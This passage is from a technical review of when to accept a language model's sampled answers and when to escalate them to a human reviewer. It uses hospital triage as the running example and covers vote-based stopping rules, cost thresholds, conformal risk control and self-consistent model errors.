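At 2–0 the chance of being right is just below the threshold of 0.92, so the simple threshold rule would send the case to the doctor. Backward induction shows that taking one more vote first costs less on average, because nine times in ten it will match and raise the chance above the threshold. At 1–1 a third vote cannot raise either answer's chance above the threshold, so the doctor should see the case at once. The resulting policy accepts an answer after three matching votes and escalates at the first disagreement. It has 74 percent coverage and a selective risk of 5.8 percent,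 and it costs about 70 per patient, compared with 80 for sending everyone to the doctor.

Vote-based stopping rules set an error rate for identifying the model's most common answer, and that rate determines the number of samples. Here the number depends on costs and on how often matching answers were correct in past cases. If the model always gave the same wrong answer for hard patients, three matching votes would be right only 77 percent of the time, and the cheapest plan would be to send every patient to the doctor without sampling.

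### Escalating before the answer is finished

Shaikh applies this reasoning within a single answer. As a small model writes, the system measures the model's uncertainty about each piece of text and updates the probability that the finished answer will be right. It then either lets the model continue or hands the task to a larger model. Shaikh proves that the best policy has one probability threshold for each step, assuming the uncertainty signals are independent given whether the answer will be right.

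One simulation had 40 steps and used a larger model that was right 90 percent of the time and a smaller one that was right 60 percent of the time. The threshold was 0.75 at the last step but between 0.02 and 0.08 at earlier steps, because waiting one more step carried a small penalty and brought new evidence. A simpler rule, which considered only whether to escalate now or finish the answer, escalated 68 percent of tasks and reached 93.4 percent accuracy. The optimal policy escalated 40 percent and reached 96.0 percent accuracy. Both beat the larger model, but Shaikh cautions against drawing conclusions from this because the simulation assumed that the larger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

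The result depends on calibrated probabilities. For the simple comparison, Shaikh proves that the average extra cost is at most $L$ times the average error in the estimated probability. With a loss $L$ of 1,000 and an average error of five percentage points, that limit is 50 per case, more than the price of a review. Wrong answers that look confident do the most damage. When the simulation made 30 percent of the failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the escalation rate fell from 47 to 37 percent although more escalation would have helped.

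The paper's one test on real models used 257 short programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B as the small model and the 7B version as the large one. Alone, the small model solved 62.3 percent of the tasks and the large one 80.9 percent. In the combined system, the small model passed a task to the large one whenever its estimated chance of success fell below one half. This happened on 37 percent of tasks, on average 29 percent of the way through the answer, and the system solved 74.7 percent overall. It generated slightly less text in total than the small model did alone, because abandoning bad attempts early saved more text than the extra calls added. But this count weights a word from either model equally, although the large one has nearly five times as many parameters, so the saving in money would be smaller. The experiment also kept the threshold constant, so it did not test backward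 induction. The large model stood in for the reviewer, so the results are little evidence of how a doctor would perform.

### Tools with a price and a delay

A hospital may have several sources to consult, such as two models, a checking program and a nurse. Li and colleagues compare such sources by evidence per unit of cost, where evidence is the average gain in the logarithm of Wald's likelihood ratio. A model that is right 70 percent of the time, whichever of two answers is true, supplies 0.34 units of evidence per query, and a doctor who is right 95 percent of the time supplies 2.65 per consultation. If a query costs 1 and a consultation costs 30, a unit of evidence costs about 3 from the model and 11 from the doctor, so on cost alone the hospital should keep asking the model.

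The penalty for waiting can reverse that ranking. In this analysis it may grow faster than the wait, as it would for a patient whose condition is worsening. Li and colleagues give an example with two models of equal speed and price, each five times as informative as the other when one particular answer is true. Using only one model costs three times as much as switching between them if the penalty is proportional to the wait, and thirteen times as much if it grows with the square of the wait.

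They also ran a simulation based on 18 language models that judged solutions to university mathematics problems. At strict error limits, a rule that switched between two models came within a few percent of the lowest cost achievable with all 18. The simulation drew each response independently, using the model's measured accuracy, so it did not test cases in which repeated answers share the same misunderstanding. In such cases, the comparison of 3 with 11 holds only for the first few queries. The analysis also assumes a fixed error limit and has no separate escalation action, so it cannot be used to decide when the last step should be human review.

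### How often reviewers are right

The threshold of 0.92 assumed a doctor who is right 95 percent of the time. Studies of routine triage report much lower accuracy, though higher than the 30 to 50 percent mentioned earlier. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 US emergency departments and estimated that about a third received the wrong triage level. Triage identified only 66 percent of critically ill patients. In Brazil, *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* compared nurses' first ratings with those physicians entered at the end of the visit, and found 17 percent of the nurses' 96,071 ratings inaccurate. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss nurses rated written cases and got 59.6 percent right.

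With the same costs as before, the thresholds for reviewers this accurate would be about 0.64, 0.80 and 0.57. These figures are based on a first rating on a five-level scale, and a doctor who chooses between two labels and has time to examine the patient should do better. Still, a hospital that assumes its doctors are 95 percent accurate without checking may send them many cases that the model would have handled better.

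A reviewer's average accuracy can also mislead, because reviewers see only the escalated cases. In Shaikh's programming test, the larger model solved 96 percent of the tasks that the smaller model had solved, but only 56 percent of those the smaller model had failed. If doctors and models find the same patients difficult, $q$ is lowest where escalation is most common. Suppose the doctor is right on 80 percent of the cases where the model's sampled answers disagree. The threshold for those cases is then 0.77, and reviewing an answer with an 85 percent chance of being right has an expected cost of 230, compared with 150 for accepting it.

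*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that real data on disagreement between AI and human readers remain scarce, even though the workload of the people who settle such cases depends on it. The closest figures come from a study of judging text, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), in which a human annotator and a language model each re-examined items on which an AI judge had disagreed with the official label. They reached the same decision on 58 percent of the items from one benchmark and 83.5 percent from another. On the first benchmark, at least one of them was therefore wrong or undecided about roughly two items in five, but the agreement rate does not show which one.

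*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of what review can find. Adjudicators reviewed 834 sections of medical text, about 95 percent of them chosen because human annotators disagreed with one another or with an AI judge. They found an error in most of these sections, so disagreement was a good way to choose sections for review. However, the adjudicators' decisions also served as the final labels, so the study cannot measure how often the adjudicators were wrong.

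Doctors' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly read 82.7 percent of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. If the triage doctor's accuracy fell by the same 11 points, from 95 to 84 percent, the threshold would drop from 0.92 to 0.81. An answer with an 88 percent chance of being right would then go to the doctor at the start of the shift but not a few hours later.

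Their system estimates such changes from the expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions. On everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than deferral that ignores time, but the experts were simulated. In a hospital the record is delayed, because how urgent a patient's case was may become clear only hours after the decision.

### What a growing queue does to the threshold

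A review costs more when other patients are waiting for the same doctor. Saketos and colleagues model this with a charge for every case in the queue in every period. If $b$ cases are waiting, each takes $m$ minutes on average and a minute's wait costs $h$, clearing the queue costs $hm\,b(b+1)/2$ in waiting time. One more case adds $hm(b+1)$, so with a fallible reviewer the threshold becomes approximately

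$$q - \frac{c + hm(b+1)}{L}.$$

If a review takes five minutes and each minute of waiting costs 2, the threshold is 0.91 when the queue is empty, 0.86 with five cases waiting and 0.81 with ten. An answer with an 88 percent chance of being right then goes to the doctor only if fewer than three cases are ahead of it. The true threshold is lower than these values because the extra case also delays patients who have not yet arrived. Saketos and colleagues calculate this effect by backward induction and find that the best threshold falls as the queue grows, and rises when reviewers work faster.

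The hospital therefore accepts more wrong answers when it is busiest. This is the best use of a fixed number of doctors, but it lets anyone who can fill the review queue weaken the check on other cases. The calculation can at least show how much a second reviewer would save.

Saketos and colleagues also have the system estimate, while it operates, how accurate the model is at each level of agreement. Only escalated cases reveal whether the model was right, so if a few lucky early results make a level look reliable, the system starts accepting answers at that level and stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate. Their algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back.

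They tested it on simulated streams of 100,000 questions. One alternative, which treated the share of matching votes as the probability of being right, was competitive on two sets of mathematics problems. On MedMCQA, however, its extra cost compared with a policy that knew the true accuracies was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning algorithm. Accuracy there hardly changed with the level of agreement unless the answers were unanimous, so an answer with 90 percent of the votes was little more likely to be right than one with 50 percent. The simulations assumed that experts were always right. Fallible experts would lower the threshold and introduce errors into the learning.

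### A fixed number of reviews

Some hospitals cannot adjust the number of reviews at all. If doctors can check only 20 answers a day, the limit acts like a higher review cost, one just high enough that 20 cases fall below the threshold. The hospital should spend those reviews where they prevent the most harm. For case $i$, a review is worth

$$(q_i - p_i)\,L_i,$$

divided by the time it takes. Suppose the model has a 60 percent chance of being right about one patient and the doctor 65 percent, while for another patient the figures are 80 and 97. The first answer is more likely to be wrong, but with equal losses the second review prevents more than three times as much harm.

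Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. Their review value score multiplies the risk of an error by its severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence. When reviewers could check only 144 answers, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. About 43 of the errors were correctable when answers were ranked by risk, compared with about 102 when they were ranked by review value.

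Despite that gain, the second queue left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because the most serious kinds were the hardest to correct. At this capacity, it skipped every answer in the main test run that overstated the scope of a finding. No human reviewers took part, and fixed rules decided which errors counted as correctable. The measure also did not count the benefit of withdrawing a wrong answer without replacing it. In triage, that would undervalue many reviews, since a doctor who is unsure of the right label can still stop a patient with chest pain from being sent home.

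## Conformal methods: thresholds set on labelled past cases

Conformal methods take past cases with known correct answers, count the wrong answers that each possible threshold would have accepted, and choose a threshold that keeps this count low. They don't require independent draws from one fixed distribution, as vote tests do, or a trustworthy probability that the model's answer is right, as the cost threshold does. The chosen threshold limits accepted wrong answers of every kind, including those the model repeats in all its samples. This limit still holds if agreement predicts correctness poorly, but more cases then go to the doctor.

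Suppose the calibration set is the fifty telephone-triage scenarios of Janiszewski and colleagues. Even the strictest voting rule, which accepts only unanimous answers, would accept twelve wrong ones. A conformal method with an error limit of 25 percent or less would therefore send every case to human review.

### Nine errors in 199 cases

The original method, conformal prediction, returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. In triage the set can hold "urgent", "can wait" or both, and if it holds both, the case is escalated. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extended the method to losses other than missing the correct answer. Here the loss is 1 if the hospital accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so escalating a case always has a loss of 0.

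Let $\lambda$ be the number of votes the leading answer needs for acceptance, and $L_n(\lambda)$ the share of the $n$ calibration cases that are both accepted and wrong at that threshold. For a limit $\alpha$, conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

With 199 cases and a 5 percent limit, the number of accepted errors plus one must be at most 10, so the hospital can allow up to nine. Suppose it runs the model ten times on each of the 199 past patients and gets these results.

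| Votes for the leading answer | Cases | Wrong | Accepted at this threshold | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 4 | 110 | 4 |
| 9 | 35 | 3 | 145 | 7 |
| 8 | 20 | 2 | 165 | 9 |
| 7 | 15 | 4 | 180 | 13 |
| 6 | 12 | 5 | 192 | 18 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 199 | 21 |

The threshold is eight votes. The patient whose runs split 7–3 goes to the doctor, because accepting such splits would raise the count to 13.

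The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 199 past cases and the new one is equally probable. The new patient is then equally likely to be any of the 200. If the hospital knew all 200 correct answers, it could choose the lowest threshold with at most ten accepted errors, and the new patient would be one of those errors with a probability of at most 10/200. Since the hospital does not know the new patient's correct answer, it counts that case as an error in advance, which adds the extra 1 in the formula. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold can only turn accepted answers into escalated ones.

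A random sample of patients from the same stream as the new ones satisfies the assumption. Patients whom doctors reviewed because the votes were split violate it, since they are harder than average. A later change in the model or the patients can also break it. With fewer than 19 labelled cases, no threshold meets a 5 percent limit, so a doctor has to review every patient.

The loss can count some mistakes more heavily than others. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. A hospital could count 1 for telling an urgent patient to wait and 0.1 for the opposite mistake, the same ratio as in the earlier cost example. A total loss of 9 would then allow, for example, six of the first mistake and thirty of the second. Unlike the cost threshold, this calculation doesn't include the cost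 of a review.

### Errors among all patients and errors among accepted answers

The 5 percent limit is on wrong accepted answers as a share of all patients, including those the doctor sees. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, can be much higher. In the table it is nine in 165, or 5.5 percent. A clinic with harder cases might accept only 30 of its 199 answers, nine of them wrong, and meet the same limit with a selective risk of 30 percent. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to votes over a model's lines of reasoning, points out that a rule that always abstains satisfies the guarantee trivially.

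Putting selective risk into the formula does not work, because it can rise when the threshold gets stricter. If five of 100 accepted answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 40 right ones, selective risk goes from 5 to 8.3 percent. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the standard guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly, and proves a replacement for the rule that picks the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate on the calibration set. For limits below one half, selective risk is at most

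$$\alpha + \frac{2(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where $K$ is the furthest the threshold moves, counted in ranked cases, when one case leaves the data. With 199 cases and a 5 percent limit, each position adds about one percentage point, so a threshold that moves by three positions on average gives a bound of 7.9 percent. The hospital can estimate $K$ by resampling its own data. The result assumes that no two cases have the same score, so a hospital that uses vote counts would have to break ties at random.

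### Conformal abstention from matching answers

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied the method to agreement among sampled answers. They took one answer from Google's Gemini Pro at temperature zero, drew ten more at a higher temperature, and asked the model which of the ten meant the same as the first. They used the number of matches as the score and conformal risk control to set the minimum score for answering rather than abstaining.

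On 4,000 questions about people's daily schedules, with a 10 percent limit and 3,200 calibration questions, the system answered 6.5 percent of the test questions wrongly and abstained on 11.2 percent. When the score was the probability of the answer's text, it answered 8.4 percent wrongly and abstained on 21.9 percent. Long answers have low probabilities whether or not they are right, which probably explains the difference. On short trivia questions, the two kinds of score performed about equally well.

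The system abstained more often when the calibration set was small. With 15 calibration questions, the formula permits no accepted errors, and the system abstained on an average of 58 percent of the test questions. With 20, the formula permits one accepted error, and the average fell to 13.5 percent.

The labels also contain errors, because a person or program must judge whether each free-text answer matches the correct one. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 schedule questions by hand, they found that a standard measure of word overlap had misjudged 45 of them. They then had the language model judge the matches and tuned its cutoff, which reduced the mistakes to four. They calculated that the true error rate could still be up to five percentage points above the measured one. That margin is as large as the hospital's 5 percent limit, so the hospital needs a more accurate way to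 label its cases if it calibrates on free-text advice.

Gemini Pro is long out of date, so these percentages would differ for a current model. Calibration cannot identify the errors that a model repeats in every sample, and only limits how often they go unreviewed.

### Trust or Escalate

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) directly limit selective risk, the error rate among accepted judgements. Their models judge which of two texts is better, and a judgement is an error if it differs from the human majority. They guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the selective risk is at most $\alpha$.

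For each threshold, they count the accepted cases $n(\lambda)$ and the errors $e(\lambda)$ among them. They then compute the highest true error rate that is still compatible with so few errors:

$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n(\lambda), R) \le e(\lambda)) \ge \delta\}.$$

Testing many thresholds raises the chance that one with too high an error rate passes by luck. Fixed-sequence testing addresses this by checking thresholds in an order set in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first one whose upper bound on the error rate exceeds the limit. It can select a threshold with too high an error rate only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Each test can therefore use the full $\delta$ instead of a share of it.

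With the hospital's table, a 5 percent limit and $\delta$ at 10 percent, the procedure fails at the first threshold, a unanimous vote. The 110 unanimous cases include four errors, or 3.6 percent, but the upper bound is 7.1 percent, so the doctor sees every patient. With a 10 percent limit, the thresholds of ten, nine and eight votes pass, with upper bounds of 7.1, 8.0 and 8.5 percent. The sequence ends at seven votes, where the upper bound is 10.4 percent. The same data met a 5 percent limit on errors among all patients, but they support only a 10 percent limit on errors among accepted answers.

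*Trust or Escalate* computes its confidence score by simulating annotators. It prompts the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different human annotator where the data allow. It then averages the probabilities the judge assigns to each choice and uses the highest average as the confidence. Because the prompt changes between runs, the outputs are not samples from one answer distribution, and a mode certificate would not apply to them. Calibration still works because the system treats past and new cases in the same way.

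On one set of chatbot answers, simulated annotators reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. Much of the improvement seems to come from varying the prompt, because even examples with random labels reduced the gap to 0.113. For a small model, Mistral-7B, the method ranked a correct judgement above a wrong one with probability 0.632, compared with 0.572 for semantic entropy computed from 20 sampled lines of reasoning.

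The judges form a cascade in which Mistral-7B evaluates every case first. Cases where its confidence is too low go to GPT-3.5, and what remains goes to GPT-4. Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge on the cases that reach it and give it a third of $\delta$. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if each judge's rate does. Cases that none of the three accepts remain unjudged, and in a hospital they would go to a doctor.

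The task was to compare summaries of online posts. The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 calibration cases. They set $\delta$ to 10 percent and the target for agreement with humans to 90 percent.

| Way of choosing the threshold | Cases judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with its stated confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
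| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Choosing the threshold that just met the target on past cases missed the target on new cases about half the time, because it left no margin for chance. Fixed-sequence testing met the target as often as guaranteed, and the share of cases it judged was only two percentage points lower.

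On chatbot conversations with a target of 85 percent agreement, increasing the number of simulated annotators from one to five raised the share of cases judged only from 60.9 to 63.2 percent, while the cost rose more than fourfold.

The cases the cascade left unjudged were also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with the majority choice 81.5 percent of the time on these cases and 90.2 percent of the time on those the cascade judged. The guarantee does not cover reviewers' mistakes on the unjudged cases.

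### Panels of judges and single answers

Later work varies what goes into the score. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses panels of three judges to compare replies in conversation, with a 10 percent limit on errors among all pairs. Running one model three times with different prompts and random seeds, then taking a majority vote, raised the share of pairs accepted from 81.5 to 97.3 percent on emotional-support conversations and from 34.6 to 49.5 percent on social chat.

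Panels of different models are harder to calibrate because their confidence scores have different scales. The researchers tried calibrating three judges separately and combining their votes only on new cases. Errors rose to between 11.8 and 15.4 percent, above the limit on all three datasets, because the panel's combined vote had not been calibrated. Their own method, MC³, fixes the ratios between the judges' thresholds and calibrates one common multiplier for the panel's vote. It accepted 46.2 percent of the social-chat pairs, compared with 36.4 percent when all judges shared one threshold.

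Cheng and colleagues do not specify how people should review the remaining pairs. Their loss assigns no penalty to abstentions, so it poorly suits a hospital where more than half of the cases might go to a doctor.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, calibrate agreement among computer programs. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so the system groups them by the results they produce on test inputs, which the model also writes. A bad input can split a group of correct programs. For example, three correct programs for Fibonacci numbers may all respond differently to a negative number, because the task doesn't define that case. The system therefore discards tests on which many programs crash or the results vary widely. Its decisions to abstain were correct more often than those of the best competing method, by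 an average of 26.5 percentage points.

Calibration can also work with a single sampled answer. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, study models that must finish within a fixed length of text. They score each answer by averaging over the tenth of its tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. This requires access to those probabilities but no repeated sampling. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5 percent limit, the formula allows at most 18 accepted errors.

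The results also show that the two error rates can differ widely. At the shorter of two length limits, a specially trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave wrong answers to 30.3 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems and right answers to 29.3 percent. After calibration, it submitted wrong answers to 5.8 percent and right answers to 16.7 percent. The error rate across all problems was therefore within the set limit, but about one in four submitted answers was wrong.

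Certifying a low selective risk takes many more accepted cases. Chen and Li calculate that a 10 percent limit with ten candidate thresholds and 90 percent confidence requires at least 44 accepted calibration cases, even if none is wrong, because they divide the error allowance among the ten thresholds. With fixed-sequence testing, 22 would be enough for the first threshold to pass. On the competition problems, their procedure issued only three certificates in 72 attempts, all at a limit of 30 percent.

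### How many cases any method must escalate

A hospital can find out in advance whether its limit is realistic. Suppose the model is wrong for 20 percent of patients and the hospital wants a selective risk of at most 5 percent. If it accepts a share $p$ of cases, the accepted ones may contain errors amounting to $0.05p$ of all patients. The escalated cases can absorb at most $1-p$, and only if every one of them is an error. Together they must account for the full 20 percent:

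$$0.20 \le 0.05\,p + (1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le 0.842.$$

At least 15.8 percent of patients must go to the doctor. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the general form. With a base error rate $\mu$ above the limit $\alpha$, and $M$ as the largest possible loss on one case, any method must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}$$

of the cases. For answers that are simply right or wrong, $M$ is 1. More calibration data or a better statistical bound cannot lower this floor, but a more accurate model can. On a task that consists of finding names in news text, with a 10 percent limit, the floor was 35.6 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 15.6 percent for one with 72 billion. If the limit applies to errors among all patients, the floor is $\mu-\alpha$, or 15 percent in the hospital's case.

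A score reaches the floor only if it ranks every wrong answer below every right one. If the score is unrelated to correctness, any group of accepted cases will have a 20 percent error rate, so the hospital has to escalate everyone. The usefulness of a conformal system therefore depends mostly on its score.

In Kotte's tests on open models with up to 72 billion parameters, agreement, measured as the share of matching answers among ten samples, separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other general-purpose score on seven of eight datasets. The probability that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one was about 0.81 on factual questions but only 0.60 on multiple-choice science questions. Random scoring would give 0.5.

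Kotte tried to certify limits of up to 20 percent on selective risk in 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. The best of three statistical bounds succeeded in 80 of them, or 11 percent. That bound uses betting, like the anytime-valid vote tests, but the bets are on labelled cases and gain when the error rate is below the limit. Many of the failures were on tasks where the models' base error was far above the limit. On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80 percent of the time, and none of the three bounds could certify a limit.

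### One sequential rule for past and new cases

Liu and colleagues observe that conformal abstention only determines whether to use a batch of answers already drawn, not how many to draw. *SAFER* (2025) also calibrates the number of samples. For each possible sample budget, it counts the past cases in which no sample was acceptable, and it chooses the smallest budget for which an upper confidence bound on the share of such cases is within the limit. If even the largest budget fails, the system abstains. But this guarantees only that an acceptable answer is among the samples, and every question still gets the same number of them.

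A hospital can combine a sequential rule with calibration by treating the whole rule as a single scoring method. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that a conformal guarantee still holds when the number of samples varies, as long as the same stopping rule runs on calibration cases and new ones. The rule may depend on the question and the samples but not on the correct answer, and it needs no guarantee of its own. Calibrating on a fixed number of samples and then stopping early on new cases breaks exchangeability, the same mismatch that raised the error rates of Cheng and colleagues' separately calibrated judges.

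Suppose the hospital runs the lead-of-four rule, with a limit of 12 samples, on all 199 past patients. Stopping early suggests strong agreement, so the number of samples the rule drew can serve as the score.

| Result of the sequential rule | Cases | Wrong | Accepted so far | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 4 | 130 | 5 | 130 | 5 |
| Stopped after 6 | 28 | 3 | 158 | 8 |
| Stopped after 8 | 14 | 2 | 172 | 10 |
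| Stopped after 10 | 7 | 2 | 179 | 12 |
| Stopped after 12 | 5 | 1 | 184 | 13 |
| No decision | 15 | 8 | 199 | 21 |

A 5 percent limit allows nine errors, so the hospital accepts an answer only if the rule stops within six samples. Every other patient goes to the doctor whatever the later votes are, so sampling can end at six for everyone without changing any decisions. This lowers the average from 5.6 samples per patient to 4.7. The lead of four comes from Wald's calculation, but the error limit depends only on the labelled cases, so it would still hold if the votes were not independent or the model favoured wrong answers.

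If the hospital calibrated the required lead instead, the proof of conformal risk control would no longer apply, because a stricter setting could produce more errors. For example, the model's answer for a patient could be right at a lead of two and wrong at a lead of four. The hospital should fix the stopping rule first, using separate cases if it wants to compare several rules, and then calibrate only the decision to accept.

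The numbers that a stopping rule produces cannot replace this step. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026) studies a similar problem, where votes over sampled images determine when a sensor has collected enough data, and shows that a threshold on the vote share is not a confidence level.

### What holds on average and what holds for one patient

The guarantee of conformal risk control is an average over both the new patient and the calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out. A hospital, however, uses the threshold from a single calibration set for every patient until it recalibrates. If the scores have no ties and the model makes more errors than the limit allows, the true rate of accepted errors across calibration sets of 199 cases follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 190. Its mean is 5 percent, but the rate is above 5 percent for almost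 half of calibration sets and above 7 percent for one in ten.

A hospital that wants 90 percent confidence in its own threshold needs a stricter limit on errors. The binomial bound from *Trust or Escalate*, applied to errors among all patients, allows five accepted errors in 199 cases instead of nine. The hospital in the last table would then accept only answers that reached a lead of four without a dissenting vote. Larger calibration sets make the difference small, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that, with enough labelled questions, methods with the stronger guarantee usually performed about as well as conformal risk control.

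Both kinds of guarantee limit errors across all patients, not the chance of error for an individual patient. If the rule stops after four matching votes, the hospital cannot conclude that this patient's answer has a 95 percent chance of being right. The errors may also fall mostly on one group. If children are a tenth of the patients, an accepted-error rate of 30 percent among children and 2.2 percent among adults still averages about 5 percent. The hospital can set a separate threshold for children, but it then needs at least 19 labelled cases of children before it can accept any of their answers at the 5 percent limit, and many more before it can accept most of those answers.

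## Whether agreement among samples shows that an answer is correct

Vote tests, cost thresholds and calibrated thresholds all tend to accept a case when the samples agree, so all three depend on how often a unanimous answer is wrong. Suppose the model makes self-consistent errors, meaning it repeats the same wrong answer in every run, on a share $s$ of cases. A rule that accepts unanimous answers then wrongly accepts at least a share $s$ of all cases. If it accepts a share $C$ of cases in total, its selective risk is at least $s/C$.

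Drawing more samples can reveal an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer with 95 percent probability, all ten runs will agree on it 60 percent of the time, and all fifty runs will agree on it 8 percent of the time. In the telephone-triage test of Janiszewski and colleagues, where 24 percent of scenarios had a unanimous wrong answer, more runs might have lowered that share somewhat, but not below $s$, the share of scenarios in which the model always gives the same wrong answer.

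A model's samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer only if its errors concentrate on one alternative. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if the most common wrong answer never holds more than $1/L$ of the probability of all wrong answers, then an answer with more than $1/L$ of the total probability must be right. When errors spread evenly over three alternatives, a share above one third is enough. When there is only one possible wrong answer, as when a hospital uses two labels, $L$ is 1 and no level of agreement is enough to show that an answer is right.

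### Errors that survive fifteen more samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing methods could find self-consistent errors. For each wrong answer given at temperature zero, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the ranges over four models and two sets of factual questions.

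| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result for semantic entropy is nearly guaranteed, because no correct answer can be scored as more certain than a unanimous wrong one. The second and third rows are more informative, because those methods do not count votes and still did worse on these errors.

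Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with model size, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may differ.

### Measurements from 2026

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers from Qwen3-8B for each question in several medical exam datasets. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, then ran a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models. Ding's figures below are for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

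| Model and questions | Agreement required | Cases that met it | Wrong among these | Accepted errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 8 of 8 | 59% | 13.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 8 of 8 | 55% | 22.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, expert-level medicine | 8 of 8 | 29% | 79.0% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 80% of 50 | 77% | 48% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | 80% of 10 | 88% | 36% | 32% |

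Newer models have replaced the last two, the Claude check used only 48 questions, and Ding notes that some GPQA items seem ambiguous or mislabelled. The exact percentages matter less than the comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.7's sampled answers agreed with each other more than those of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Opus's majority answer was right slightly less often (58 percent versus 63 percent), and its high-agreement answers were wrong more often (36 percent versus 20 percent).

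*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine. Among models with equal scores on medical benchmarks, those that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict whether the model made mistakes on that topic. A hospital that chooses a model for its consistent answers may therefore get one that is harder to check.

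Some agreement arises only because every sample has the options in the same order. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35 percent of questions. Reordering the options between runs would expose such cases, but it would miss many other errors. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that when language models answered each question eight times with reordered options, 17.8 to 21.5 percent of their unanimous answers were wrong.

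### How training and reasoning change the spread of answers

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The effect remained in a comparison limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

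Reasoning also lowered the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. For a hospital this is better overall, even though disagreement becomes a weaker warning of the errors that remain.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, also often narrows the spread. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes falling entropy as a recurring limitation of training on automatically checked answers. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the fall may reflect fewer errors, less variety in wording or the loss of alternative correct solutions, and that measuring total entropy does not show which.

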